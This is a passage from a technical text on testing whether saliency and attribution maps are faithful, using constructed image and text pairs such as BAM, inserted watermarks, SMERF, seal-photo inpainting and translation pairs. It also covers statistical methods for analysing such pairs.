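The pair counts as a success for input dependence because 0.20 is less than 0.35. The contrast between the two networks on this picture is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The test for input independence uses a different dog, whose pixels the researchers adjust until the logits barely change. If adding this dog raises the average from 0.35 to 0.37, a change of about 6%, the method passes. If the average rises to 0.50, a change of 43%, the method fails.

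The rescaling can make a pair count as a success even when the average score in the area is unchanged. If that average is 2 in both pictures but the highest score elsewhere doubles from 4 to 8, the rescaled average falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

### Results on BAM

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both input dependence, on which a randomly chosen area scores about 50%, and input independence. Most other methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, gave much higher scores to the added dog in more than 80% of pictures.

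Grad-CAM scored highest on model contrast among the saliency methods. Only TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept instead of scoring pixels, scored higher. SmoothGrad came after Grad-CAM, and the plain gradient scored poorly. The gradient therefore rarely highlighted an irrelevant object in the scene network, but its maps for the two networks differed less than they should have.

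Input independence provides weaker evidence than input dependence. Equal logits don't prove that the network ignores the dog, because the effects of the dog's different parts may cancel out. The researchers also ran this test on a network trained only on plain scenes, so any pasted dog was unfamiliar to it.

Yang and Kim varied the importance of the dog more finely by training ten further scene networks. The training images for the first had dogs in every picture of one scene class, bamboo forest, those for the second had dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog is less informative about the scene when more classes contain dogs. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, removing them cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When dogs appeared in seven or more, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed these drops closely,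 while Guided Backprop outlined the dog in every case. But the dog's importance fell mainly in one step, between six and seven classes, so the ten networks are a weaker test of fine distinctions than their number might suggest.

### Making the model depend on an inserted mark

A model doesn't necessarily use every feature that predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues criticise BAM on this ground, since a scene network could rely on the background alone however well the dog predicted the scene. Yang and Kim's accuracy drops show that the networks that saw dogs in up to six classes didn't rely on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues designed their own data so that high accuracy proves that the network uses the feature.

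1. Take pictures from two classes. Keep each label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other class otherwise. No network that relies on the original content can now have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1 - r)$.
2. Insert a mark, such as a watermark, in every picture whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the marked pictures and the new labels. If its accuracy is above the ceiling, it must be using the mark.

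With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the ceiling is 50%. A network can exceed this by luck on a small test set, but on 200 pictures the probability of getting at least 60% right by guessing is about 0.3%, and the probability of reaching 95% is negligible. The same picture with and without the mark then forms a pair with a known correct answer, and the network can classify both versions correctly because the label depends on the mark.

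The absence of a mark can also be evidence. Suppose pictures in one class have a watermark at the top and pictures in the other have one at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class just by checking that the top is empty, and a faithful map would highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the marks could occupy. If $R$ is this combined area and $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, they measure

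$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect network trained with $r = 0.5$, they expect this share to be close to 1.

### How often the maps found the mark

The researchers collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species that networks often confuse. They trained 100 networks, each on a pair of similar species, and altered the pictures in one of five ways: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%.

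None of the five saliency methods consistently placed nearly all of its score in the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its score there when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a map of random scores. SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration. All the methods detected a watermark more reliably when it was present than when its absence was the evidence.

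SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although the networks relied on both. This is a serious weakness for anyone who uses saliency maps to look for hidden faults in a dataset, because people can already see the large marks.

But 69% may be closer to the correct answer than it appears. High accuracy shows that the mark decides nearly every prediction, but the rest of the picture can still affect the logits. Suppose the mark moves the difference between the two logits by 5 in either direction, while the bird moves it by 2. The network is always right, but a faithful map would give the mark only 5/7, or 71%, of the total. A tester can check for this by swapping the birds while leaving the marks in place and measuring how far the logits move.

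Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$, which made the birds informative again and let the network rely partly on the bird and partly on the mark. The Shapley value gives a lower limit for the mark's share. If the value of a set of features is the accuracy it makes possible, that value is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the mark alone, at most $r$ with the bird alone and 1 with both. The mark adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least $1 - r$ if it comes second, so its average contribution is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$. The total gain is 0.5, so the mark's share should be at least $1.5 - r$, or 0.7 when $r = 0.8$. The share that SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but the researchers saw no such trend for the other alterations.

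They ran a similar test on attention weights, which people sometimes read as explanations of text models. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model's accuracy was over 97%, so it must have relied on the articles. These made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

### Simulated tasks with a known rule

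The tests described so far involve one decisive feature, but real models often combine several. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built SMERF, a benchmark in which the network has to learn a rule that may involve more than one object. The pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with white shapes at random positions on a black background. Each can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter, a large box or none, and a small box or none, which gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations.

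In two of the seven tasks, the label depends on a single object, such as whether the large box is present. In the other five, it depends on several. One rule gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Another bases the label on the letter when the large box is absent and on the small box when the large box is present. After training a network on a task, the researchers test it on new pictures of every combination the rule covers. They can also compare pictures that differ in a single object to confirm which objects determine the prediction.

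They then measure how much of the map's total score falls on the relevant objects, and count more than half as a success.

- On the single-object tasks, most methods passed on average. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop were among those that failed.
- Even on these tasks, scores on the relevant object fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the picture.
- On the tasks with several objects, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those on a reference input, only just reached one half on average. Grad-CAM fell further.
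- Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object in the example pictures, whatever the rule, so a user couldn't have worked out from the maps which rule the network had learned.

The gradient was one of the best methods on two of the three BAM scores but fails on SMERF, probably because the benchmarks measure different things. Input dependence only requires an area's average score to fall from one picture to the other. SMERF requires more than half of the total score to lie on objects that may be tiny. The large box covers 2.4% of the picture, so a map with faint scores spread over the background can easily fail.

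Even when the rule is known, the correct map isn't always clear. If a picture contains the large box but not the small one, the second rule described above gives the label 0 because the small box is missing. In SMERF, the correct map highlights the large box. A method that also highlighted the empty background, where a small box could have appeared, would score worse, even though the network has to check that area. Irrelevant objects may also affect the logits even when accuracy is near perfect, as inserted marks may. AttributionLab avoids this uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand.

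### Removing animals and changing backgrounds

Natural photographs allow a looser version of the same design. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, the seal study mentioned earlier, started with 44 drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska, in which the researchers' detector had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and used Stable Diffusion to edit them.

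| Edit | Edited pictures | No seal detected |
|---|---|---|
| Seals replaced with ice or water | 44 | 81.8% |
| Seals replaced with boats | 44 | 59.1% |
| Seals pasted onto new backgrounds | 660 | 6.4% |

The first and last rows suggest that the detector relies mainly on the seals rather than their surroundings. The boat results are harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in only 20 pictures. The detector labelled half of these boats as seals.

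In eight of the 44 pictures, the detector still reported seals after they had been removed. The paper gives the average confidence for these eight as 0.108, which is too low because a detection has to reach 0.40 to count. The published formula averages over all 44 pictures and enters zero for those with no detection, which implies an average of about 0.59 for the eight. Detection confidence therefore remained fairly high in these pictures. Either the edits left parts of the animals behind, or the detector responded to something else.

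The figure of 6.4% for new backgrounds may be too low, because the study counts a change only if the detector finds no seals anywhere in a picture. On some backgrounds, the detector labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals, which would hide the loss of the real seal. The results also varied widely between the 15 backgrounds. The detector found nothing in 31.8% of the beach pictures, but almost always found something in the desert and office pictures.

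These experiments tested the detector but computed no saliency maps. In a companion study, *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) computed maps for a different seal detector but made only simple edits to the pictures. Covering the seals removed the detections in 97% of pictures, adding noise did so in 80% and blurring in 21%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can make the input unfamiliar to the detector.

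A tester could combine the two approaches. If the detector finds the same seal with similar confidence on ice and in a desert, the saliency map for that detection should stay mainly on the seal in both pictures. The expected change is less certain than in BAM, because nobody trained this detector to ignore the background, and the only evidence that it does comes from the edited pictures.

### Checks on a set of constructed pairs

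Before comparing any saliency maps, the tester should check the pairs and the model:

1. Measure accuracy separately on the two halves of the set, and count how many individual predictions are right on both. If the edit changes the true label, as an inserted mark can, judge each picture by its own label.
2. Show that the model uses the feature that the edit changes. Removing the feature should reduce accuracy to chance, as it did for BAM's object network, or the accuracy should be above a ceiling that the model couldn't pass without it.
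3. Change the supposedly irrelevant parts and record the logits as well as the predictions. If the logits move, a faithful map may have to give those parts some of the score.
4. Look for traces of editing. One way is to make a sham edit, such as repainting a patch of ice that never contained a seal. The model's output should hardly change. Another is to train a small network to separate edited pictures from untouched ones, though it may pick up real differences in content too.
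5. Include every area where the absence of a feature could be evidence.
6. Repeat the comparison with randomly chosen areas of the same size, to find the score that a meaningless map would get.

Editing traces matter most when they differ between the two pictures in a pair. BAM reduces this risk during training by pasting an object into every picture, so the cut edges don't reveal the scene. In the seal study, an automatic segmentation tool outlined each animal. If the outline is too tight, part of the seal remains after removal, and if it is too loose, some of the old ice moves with the seal to the new background. The choice of edit can matter even when the results look much alike to people. In one case, the detector found nothing after one removal and a seal with a confidence of 0.45 after another.

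### Whether the results apply to ordinary models

The main objection to this design is that a saliency method may behave differently on a model built for a test than on one trained for a real task. An inserted watermark is simpler and more localised than the shape of a tumour, and a network trained on random labels may have learned little besides the watermark.

Yang and Kim accept that they can't guarantee the same results on real images, but argue that BAM is an easier test and that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues similarly describe SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. They have some evidence for this, because when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below one half, even for rules involving a single object. Performance also dropped on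 complex rules in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and in networks trained to resist adversarial changes.

Zhou and colleagues add that marks like theirs occur in popular datasets and affect models' decisions. Their results are therefore directly relevant to people who use saliency maps to search for such faults.

These replies are convincing for methods that ignore a feature the model clearly depends on, but less so for small differences in rank, because an artificial test isn't easier in every respect. For example, a coarse Grad-CAM map may spill over the edges of a 4-by-4 box and still be precise enough for a large photograph. A good result also generalizes less reliably than a bad one, since a method that finds a watermark may still miss a diffuse texture or a combination of features.

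Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen saliency method finds it. For the X-ray network in the earlier examples, developers would keep the same architecture and films, reassign the labels, and add a small mark of the kind a scanner might print. If the method fails to highlight the mark in this network, then its failure to highlight a marker in the original network is poor evidence that the original network ignores the marker.

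## Paired texts for language models

A tester can't alter a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, because every edit to a text adds, removes or replaces whole characters or words. This makes it harder to build two texts whose saliency maps should differ in a known way.

### Deletion, alignment and meaning

Deleting words often leaves text that nobody would write. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which becomes "gorgeous seductive" if a tester keeps only the two highest-ranked words. The model may then react to the broken grammar as well as the missing evidence, especially if it was not trained on texts with missing words.

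Two versions of a text can also differ in length, so the tester has to match their words before comparing saliency maps. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typo can turn one token into three. If a word with a score of 3 splits into three tokens that each score 1, adding the token scores keeps the word's score at 3, while averaging them reduces it to 1.

The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient methods score every number in the list. If $u_{jk}$ is the score of number $k$ for word $j$, there are two common ways to get a single score for the word:

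$$s_j = \sum_k u_{jk} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\sum_k u_{jk}^2}$$

The first keeps the sign, so positive and negative scores can cancel, while the second is never negative. For the scores 3 and −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 4.2.

A rewording may change the meaning. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, replaced words with supposed synonyms, which turned "artful" into "disingenuous" in a favourable film review. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, tried and rejected a dictionary that changed "last year's taxes" to "endure year's taxes".

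### Sentences from the same template

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) took their pairs from sentences that share a template, so the words largely line up. One pair is "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They assume that if a model predicts "she" next in both sentences, it does so for the same reason, so its saliency maps should match.

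The researchers tested three language models. To explain only the choice of gender, they replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts "feminine" or "masculine". They used a second set of sentences, such as "the consultant that loves the parents", to test whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb. The gender sentences came from 254 templates and the number sentences from 24. The researchers paired the first sentence from each template with the others from that template.

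Each word's signed score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient. Scores for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are computed the same way. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the two saliency maps in a pair. The LSTM and QRNN are recurrent networks, which pass information along the sentence from word to word.

| Model and task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
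|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, number | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, gender | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| QRNN, number | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| QRNN, gender | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, number | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Transformer, gender | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

SmoothGrad did best on the transformer and Integrated Gradients on the LSTM. Even closely related models gave different results. When the researchers replaced the QRNN with a smaller network trained to imitate it, the correlation for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.45 to 0.73 on number and from 0.50 to 0.89 on gender.

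Ding and Koehn call this agreement faithfulness, but it measures stability. A low score counts against a method only if the model treats both sentences alike, which is doubtful for the number sentences because the models chose the correct form only 56 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model this close to chance may rely on the subject in one sentence and on the nearest noun in the next, and faithful maps would then differ. The paper describes no filter for pairs whose prediction changed. Replacing "nun" with "woman" also changes the embedding that multiplies the gradient, so the word's score can change even if the gradient doesn't.

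### Translations as pairs

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translations as pairs, because a translated sentence is still natural text. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples and compared maps as follows:

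1. Compute a map for the English text and another for its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French.
2. Match the words with awesome-align, a word-alignment program.
3. Give each English word the sum of its counterparts' scores. For example, "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr" in German, so it gets the score of "20" plus the score of "Uhr".
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these scores and those in the English map.

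When they matched words at random instead, the correlations fell to nearly zero. These are the average correlations for the methods that score every number in the embedding:

| Method | Signed average | Unsigned length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Embedding alone | 0.56 | 0.70 |

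Three methods that give one score per word did poorly. A sampled version of SHAP scored 0.23, occlusion (hiding one word at a time) scored 0.15, and LIME scored 0.04.

The last row of the table is a serious problem for treating this agreement as faithfulness. The map in that row uses only the embeddings, before the model has combined any words. It would stay the same if we explained another class or replaced all the later layers with random weights, yet its unsigned version scores almost as high as the best method. The result for gradient times input depends mostly on how the tester combines the scores. Its signed average, which scores 0.06, ranks words in the same order as the sum that Ding and Koehn used.

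Zaman and Belinkov also argue that their test distinguishes between methods better than removal tests do, because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across methods, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for two removal tests. But much of that spread comes from the difference between signed and unsigned scores. The translations are natural text, but they were still unlike the examples used to train the models on the task, which were all in English.

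### Accuracy and agreement across languages

The researchers repeated the test on the three languages in which the models were least accurate. The agreement figures are averages over all the saliency methods.

| Language | Accuracy | Agreement with English map |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Bulgarian | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Thai | 0.63 | 0.14 |
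| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.58 | 0.27 |

Accuracy and agreement correlate at 0.83 across the seven languages. Changed predictions could explain some of this correlation, since the two maps may then explain different classes. Accuracy in English was about 0.83, which implies that 20% to 54% of predictions differed between English and Thai, and 6% to 40% between English and Spanish.

Zaman and Belinkov also explained the loss for the correct label, so that the label was the same in both languages. This raised the agreement of sampled SHAP from 0.23 to 0.27 and of occlusion from 0.15 to 0.20, as we would expect if changed predictions had lowered the original figures. The change made little difference to most of the unsigned maps.

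Accuracy can't fully explain the differences in agreement. Thai has the highest accuracy of the three weakest languages but by far the lowest agreement. Written Thai doesn't put spaces between words, which may make alignment less reliable. XLM-R was also more accurate than mBERT on the four main languages (78% versus 72%), but its maps agreed less for 8 of the 13 ways of computing them.

The researchers partly controlled for accuracy by restricting their main comparison to languages that the models handle well. But their score averages over all pairs, whether or not the prediction changed. A better control would be to use only the examples that a model classifies the same way in every language, and to check a sample of the alignments by hand.

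When each language is tested on different texts, differences between datasets can look like differences between languages. Translating the same texts avoids this problem. In a removal test on GPT-2, an older language model, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention maps beat random sets of words 15.8% of the time on reviews written in French, but 37.6% of the time on English reviews translated into French. For German, the figure was 52.4% on original reviews and 34.1% on translated ones.

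### Fluent replacements for the top-ranked tokens

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) made removal tests more natural by having a second language model rewrite the text. They studied autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and are usually not trained on masked text.

To train the second model, called the editor, they hid 5 to 50% of the tokens in each training text and taught it to restore the original, given the text's label. The test then works as follows:

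1. Ask the tested model to classify a text, and compute a map that explains why it preferred its first choice of label to its second.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the map ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the second-choice label, and let it fill the gaps.
4. If the tested model's answer doesn't change, mask another 10%, up to 50%.

A map does well if the answer changes after little masking.

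To check whether the new texts were unusual, the researchers measured the probability the tested model assigned to them. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution texts among film reviews in which they replaced the tokens with the largest gradients. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one trained further on these reviews and one trained to follow general instructions.

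| Replacement | Trained on reviews | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Mask symbol | 0.0 | 94.8 |

For the general model, the damage also depended on the saliency method. Deleting the tokens chosen by KernelSHAP, a sampled form of SHAP, made 81.4% of the texts unusual. A deletion test would therefore compare the two methods on texts with very different amounts of damage.

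The near-zero figures for the model trained on reviews are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh say this training made the model less sensitive to corrupted text. The training could also have made the model's probabilities a poor guide to whether a text is unusual.

On the model trained on reviews, all the replacements gave similar rankings of the saliency methods. On the general model, only the editors agreed closely, while deletion and masking gave different rankings. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the Pythia-1.4B editor, where lower is better.

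| Method | Trained on reviews | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Integrated Gradients did no better than random order, but the researchers used only five steps between the baseline and the input, so they may have tested a poor approximation of the method. For the general model on news articles, no method consistently beat random order.

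Agreement between editors doesn't prove that their rankings are correct, because they all learned the same task in the same way. An editor can also change the answer by using a position that mattered little before. If a map wrongly ranks "truly" first in "The film is truly good", the editor can replace it with "not", which changes the answer and gives the map full credit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

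### Work from 2026

The choice of replacement also matters for larger models. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters by keeping the top 20% of tokens and comparing the result with 50 random selections. On a sentence-pair task, Llama 3.2's attention maps beat random selections 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other texts. On long film reviews, the maps did better with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). The replacements produce texts such as "gorgeous a seductive an", so neither method's figures are clearly right.

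Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that a paired test needs a harmless edit as a control. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. As the control, they recommend a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit of interest. They studied answers, not saliency maps, but the same control would show how much a map changes after any edit of that size.

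Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, built 100 pairs by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence. They scored GPT-2's internal features instead of words, and tested whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. The result was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deletions may have come out near chance because a deleted word leaves nothing to score. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in only 77% of deletions and 70% of additions, so a tester can't assume that an apparently decisive edit changes the output as expected.

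Long prompts raise a further difficulty because they often repeat information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each passage by the information it adds to the rest of the prompt. Two identical passages therefore both score zero, whereas SHAP would divide the credit equally between them. The paper also states that adding a redundant passage leaves the original scores unchanged, which contradicts its result for identical copies. The tester has to decide which of these definitions the saliency map should follow before using a repeated passage as a test pair.

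### One review with two edits

Take the invented review "We saw it on Tuesday and the acting was superb." Suppose a model adds up a contribution from each word to get the positive logit minus the negative logit. We make two edited versions. In one, a typing error turns "Tuesday" into "Teusday", which the model reads as three tokens. In the other, "dreadful" replaces "superb". A faithful map of the logit difference would give these scores:

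| Word | Original | Typing error | Decisive word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday / Teusday | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| acting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| superb / dreadful | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.2 |
| All other words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.4 | 3.4 | −2.8 |

After the typing error, the map should stay the same once we add up the scores of the three tokens. After the decisive edit, the last word's score should fall by 6.2, the same amount as the logit difference. In a real model, the scores of other words may change too, because words affect one another.

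We can see the second change only if we keep the signs and explain the same logit difference both times. With absolute values, the last word scores 3.0 and then 3.2, so the maps look almost identical. Replacing "superb" with a neutral word such as "silent" avoids this problem, because the score should then fall to about zero with or without signs.

What we can conclude depends on whether the model's answer changes:

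| Edit | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | If the logits also stay the same, a large change in the map suggests an unstable method. | The error mattered to the model, so a faithful map may have to change. Set the pair aside and count it. |
| Decisive word | The model may not have relied on the word as we assumed, so the expected change is uncertain. | The map should change at that word. If it doesn't, this is evidence against its faithfulness. |

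The model is right to change its answer after the decisive edit, because that edit also changes the review's true label, but changing its answer after the typing error is a mistake.

The misspelled word has to be one that the model's prediction doesn't depend on. Atmakuri and colleagues instead began with the word that Integrated Gradients scored highest, turning "astounding" into "astoumding" in one review. Such misspellings changed the saliency map substantially in 86% of sentences while the predicted label stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the method isn't robust, but the prediction may have depended on other words once the misspelling removed the main evidence for it.

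## Analysing the pairs and reporting the result

Each pair gives the tester two model outputs and two saliency maps for the same image. The analysis should compare them within each pair before averaging across pairs. Averaging the results separately over the original and perturbed images hides which images changed and usually makes the result less precise.

### Differences within each pair

Suppose we want to know which of two perturbations changes a method's maps more. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the loss of similarity under the first perturbation and $b_i$ the loss under the second. We subtract within each image, $d_i = a_i - b_i$, and then average. Averaging first and subtracting afterwards gives the same estimate, but the calculation of its uncertainty then ignores the last term of this formula:

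$$\text{Var}(a - b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

Some images have saliency maps that change easily under almost any perturbation. This makes the covariance positive, and subtracting within each image removes that shared variation.

Wei and colleagues used 44 image classifiers to measure how much pairing improves estimates of changes in accuracy. Under digital corruptions, the variance of the paired difference was about a third of the unpaired variance, so an unpaired test would need about three times as many images for the same precision. For photographs of printed images taken in the harshest conditions, pairing hardly helped (the ratio of the two variances was 0.98) because the models got almost everything wrong.

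To get a confidence interval, the tester can resample the images:

1. Compute $d_i$ for every image.
2. Draw as many images as the set contains, with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Each draw has to take an image together with all its pairs. If a tester makes ten noisy copies of each of 200 photographs, there are 2,000 pairs but only 200 independent photographs. Treating the pairs as independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. For the same reason, we should resample patients if some have several X-rays, and templates if many test sentences come from the same one.

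Resampling images shows how much the result might vary with other images, but not with other models. Wei and colleagues therefore also resampled groups of related models.

### Which questions need the link between images

Wei and colleagues also worked out what we can learn from the two sets of predictions without knowing which original image belongs to which perturbed image. A prediction is "confident" here if the model's highest probability reaches a fixed threshold.

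| Question | Needs the link? |
|---|---|
| How far did accuracy fall? | No |
| How far did average confidence fall over all images? | No |
| How many perturbed images got a confident wrong answer? | No |
| How many predictions changed? | Yes |
| How far did the true class's probability fall on images classified correctly both times? | Yes |
| How many confident correct answers became confident errors? | Yes |

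In their two-image example, there are two classes, and the threshold for a confident prediction is 0.8. The true class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 before the perturbation, and 0.6 and 0.2 after it. If 0.9 fell to 0.6 and 0.6 fell to 0.2, the first image is still classified correctly but lost 0.3 in probability. If instead 0.9 fell to 0.2 and the other image stayed at 0.6, a confident correct answer became a confident error. Accuracy and average confidence are the same in both cases.

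Published accuracies alone can leave the share of images that switched between right and wrong very uncertain. On digitally corrupted photographs, the accuracies for each class narrowed the share of images classified correctly both times to a range that averaged 13.8 percentage points wide. The share that switched could therefore vary over about 28 points, when the actual figure was 13.9%. Also publishing the number of images in each class that were right both times would determine this share, but would leave some questions about confidence unanswered. Publishing one row per image, with both predictions and both probabilities, avoids the problem.

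Measuring map similarity always requires the link between the two maps in a pair. If one map moves from left to right and another from right to left, the average map doesn't change. Summaries of a map's overall size can also miss a change. Zhang and colleagues found this in a concept bottleneck model that takes its concepts from image crops. At the strongest level of damage, the entropy of the concept scores changed by less than 0.001, but the top concept changed in 91% of ImageNet photographs.

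### Reference levels for a similarity score

To interpret a similarity of 0.65, the tester needs to know what the same measure gives when nothing has changed and when the two maps are unrelated.

The upper reference is the similarity between two maps of the same unaltered image, computed with different random seeds. It is 1 for a deterministic method, but can be much lower for LIME or SmoothGrad. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) compares every pair among $M$ repeated maps by SSIM, which gives $M(M-1)/2$ values, or 45 for ten maps. If the values are low, the tester should use more samples per map before perturbing anything.

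A lower reference comes from maps of unrelated images. Many methods favour the centre of the picture or produce smooth blobs, so even unrelated maps can look alike. Comparing images with the same predicted class also shows how far the maps share a pattern typical of that class. If $R$ is the average similarity for repeated maps, $U$ for unrelated images and $S$ for the perturbed pairs, then

$$\frac{S - U}{R - U}$$

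is 1 when the perturbation does no more than a new random seed, and 0 when the maps are no more alike than those of unrelated images. With $R = 0.95$, $U = 0.40$ and $S = 0.65$, it is 0.45. The tester should publish the three levels as well, because the ratio becomes erratic when $R$ and $U$ are close.

A random map gives a second lower reference point. Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise on four similarity measures, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. Two random maps compared with each other scored 0.078 on one measure and about zero on the others. Pure noise is easy to beat because real maps are smoother, so blurring the noise until it is as smooth as the maps makes the comparison fairer.

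Random controls can still show that a method is weak. Conti and colleagues used their repeated runs to count how many top features kept a clearly separated order. On a mobile phone dataset, random scores did at least as well as DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, for 82% of inputs.

Some similarity between saliency maps comes from the picture itself, whatever the network has learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a saliency method called SEAMS, compares a trained network's maps with those of the same network after randomising all its weights. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the average Pearson correlation was 0.28 and the cosine similarity 0.36, but the highlighted regions overlapped by only 0.04. Each measure therefore needs its own reference levels, because a correlation of 0.3 after a perturbation would be barely above the randomised network's, while an overlap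 of 0.3 would be far above it.

### Plotting map change against output change

A scatter plot can show whether saliency maps change more when the model's output changes more. Each point is one pair. The horizontal axis shows the absolute change in the explained logit, and the vertical axis shows how far the similarity between the pair's maps falls below the level for repeated maps. Different colours can mark the perturbations, and hollow points can mark pairs whose predicted class changed.

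Points at the top left deserve a closer look because the map changed while the output stayed nearly the same. The saliency method may be unstable, or the model may have reached the same output from different evidence. Points at the bottom right may come from a map that doesn't respond to the model, or from a faithful map whose scores all shrank in proportion, a change that the usual similarity measures don't detect.

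The tester can then ask whether one perturbation changes maps more than another at the same output change. A simple regression does this:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 |\Delta f_i| + \beta_2 z_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the loss of similarity, $\Delta f_i$ is the change in the logit, and $z_i$ is 1 for the perturbation of interest and 0 for the other. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the difference in similarity loss between the perturbations after adjusting for the change in the logit. The estimate is trustworthy only over the range of logit changes where both perturbations have points, and only if a straight line fits those points reasonably well. Each image contributes two rows, so the tester should again resample whole images.

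Adjusting for the change in output can remove part of a real effect, because the perturbation causes that change. Suppose blur wipes out a marker in the corner of an X-ray. The network loses evidence, so the logit falls and a faithful map moves away from the corner. If we adjust for the fall in the logit, we subtract much of that movement, although the blur caused all of it. A person looking at the heatmap would see the full change. The unadjusted figure measures how much blur changes the map, while the adjusted figure shows whether blur changes it more than another perturbation that affects the output equally.

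### A control with the same drop in output

A tester can also match the output change directly, by tuning a second perturbation for each image. The following example is invented.

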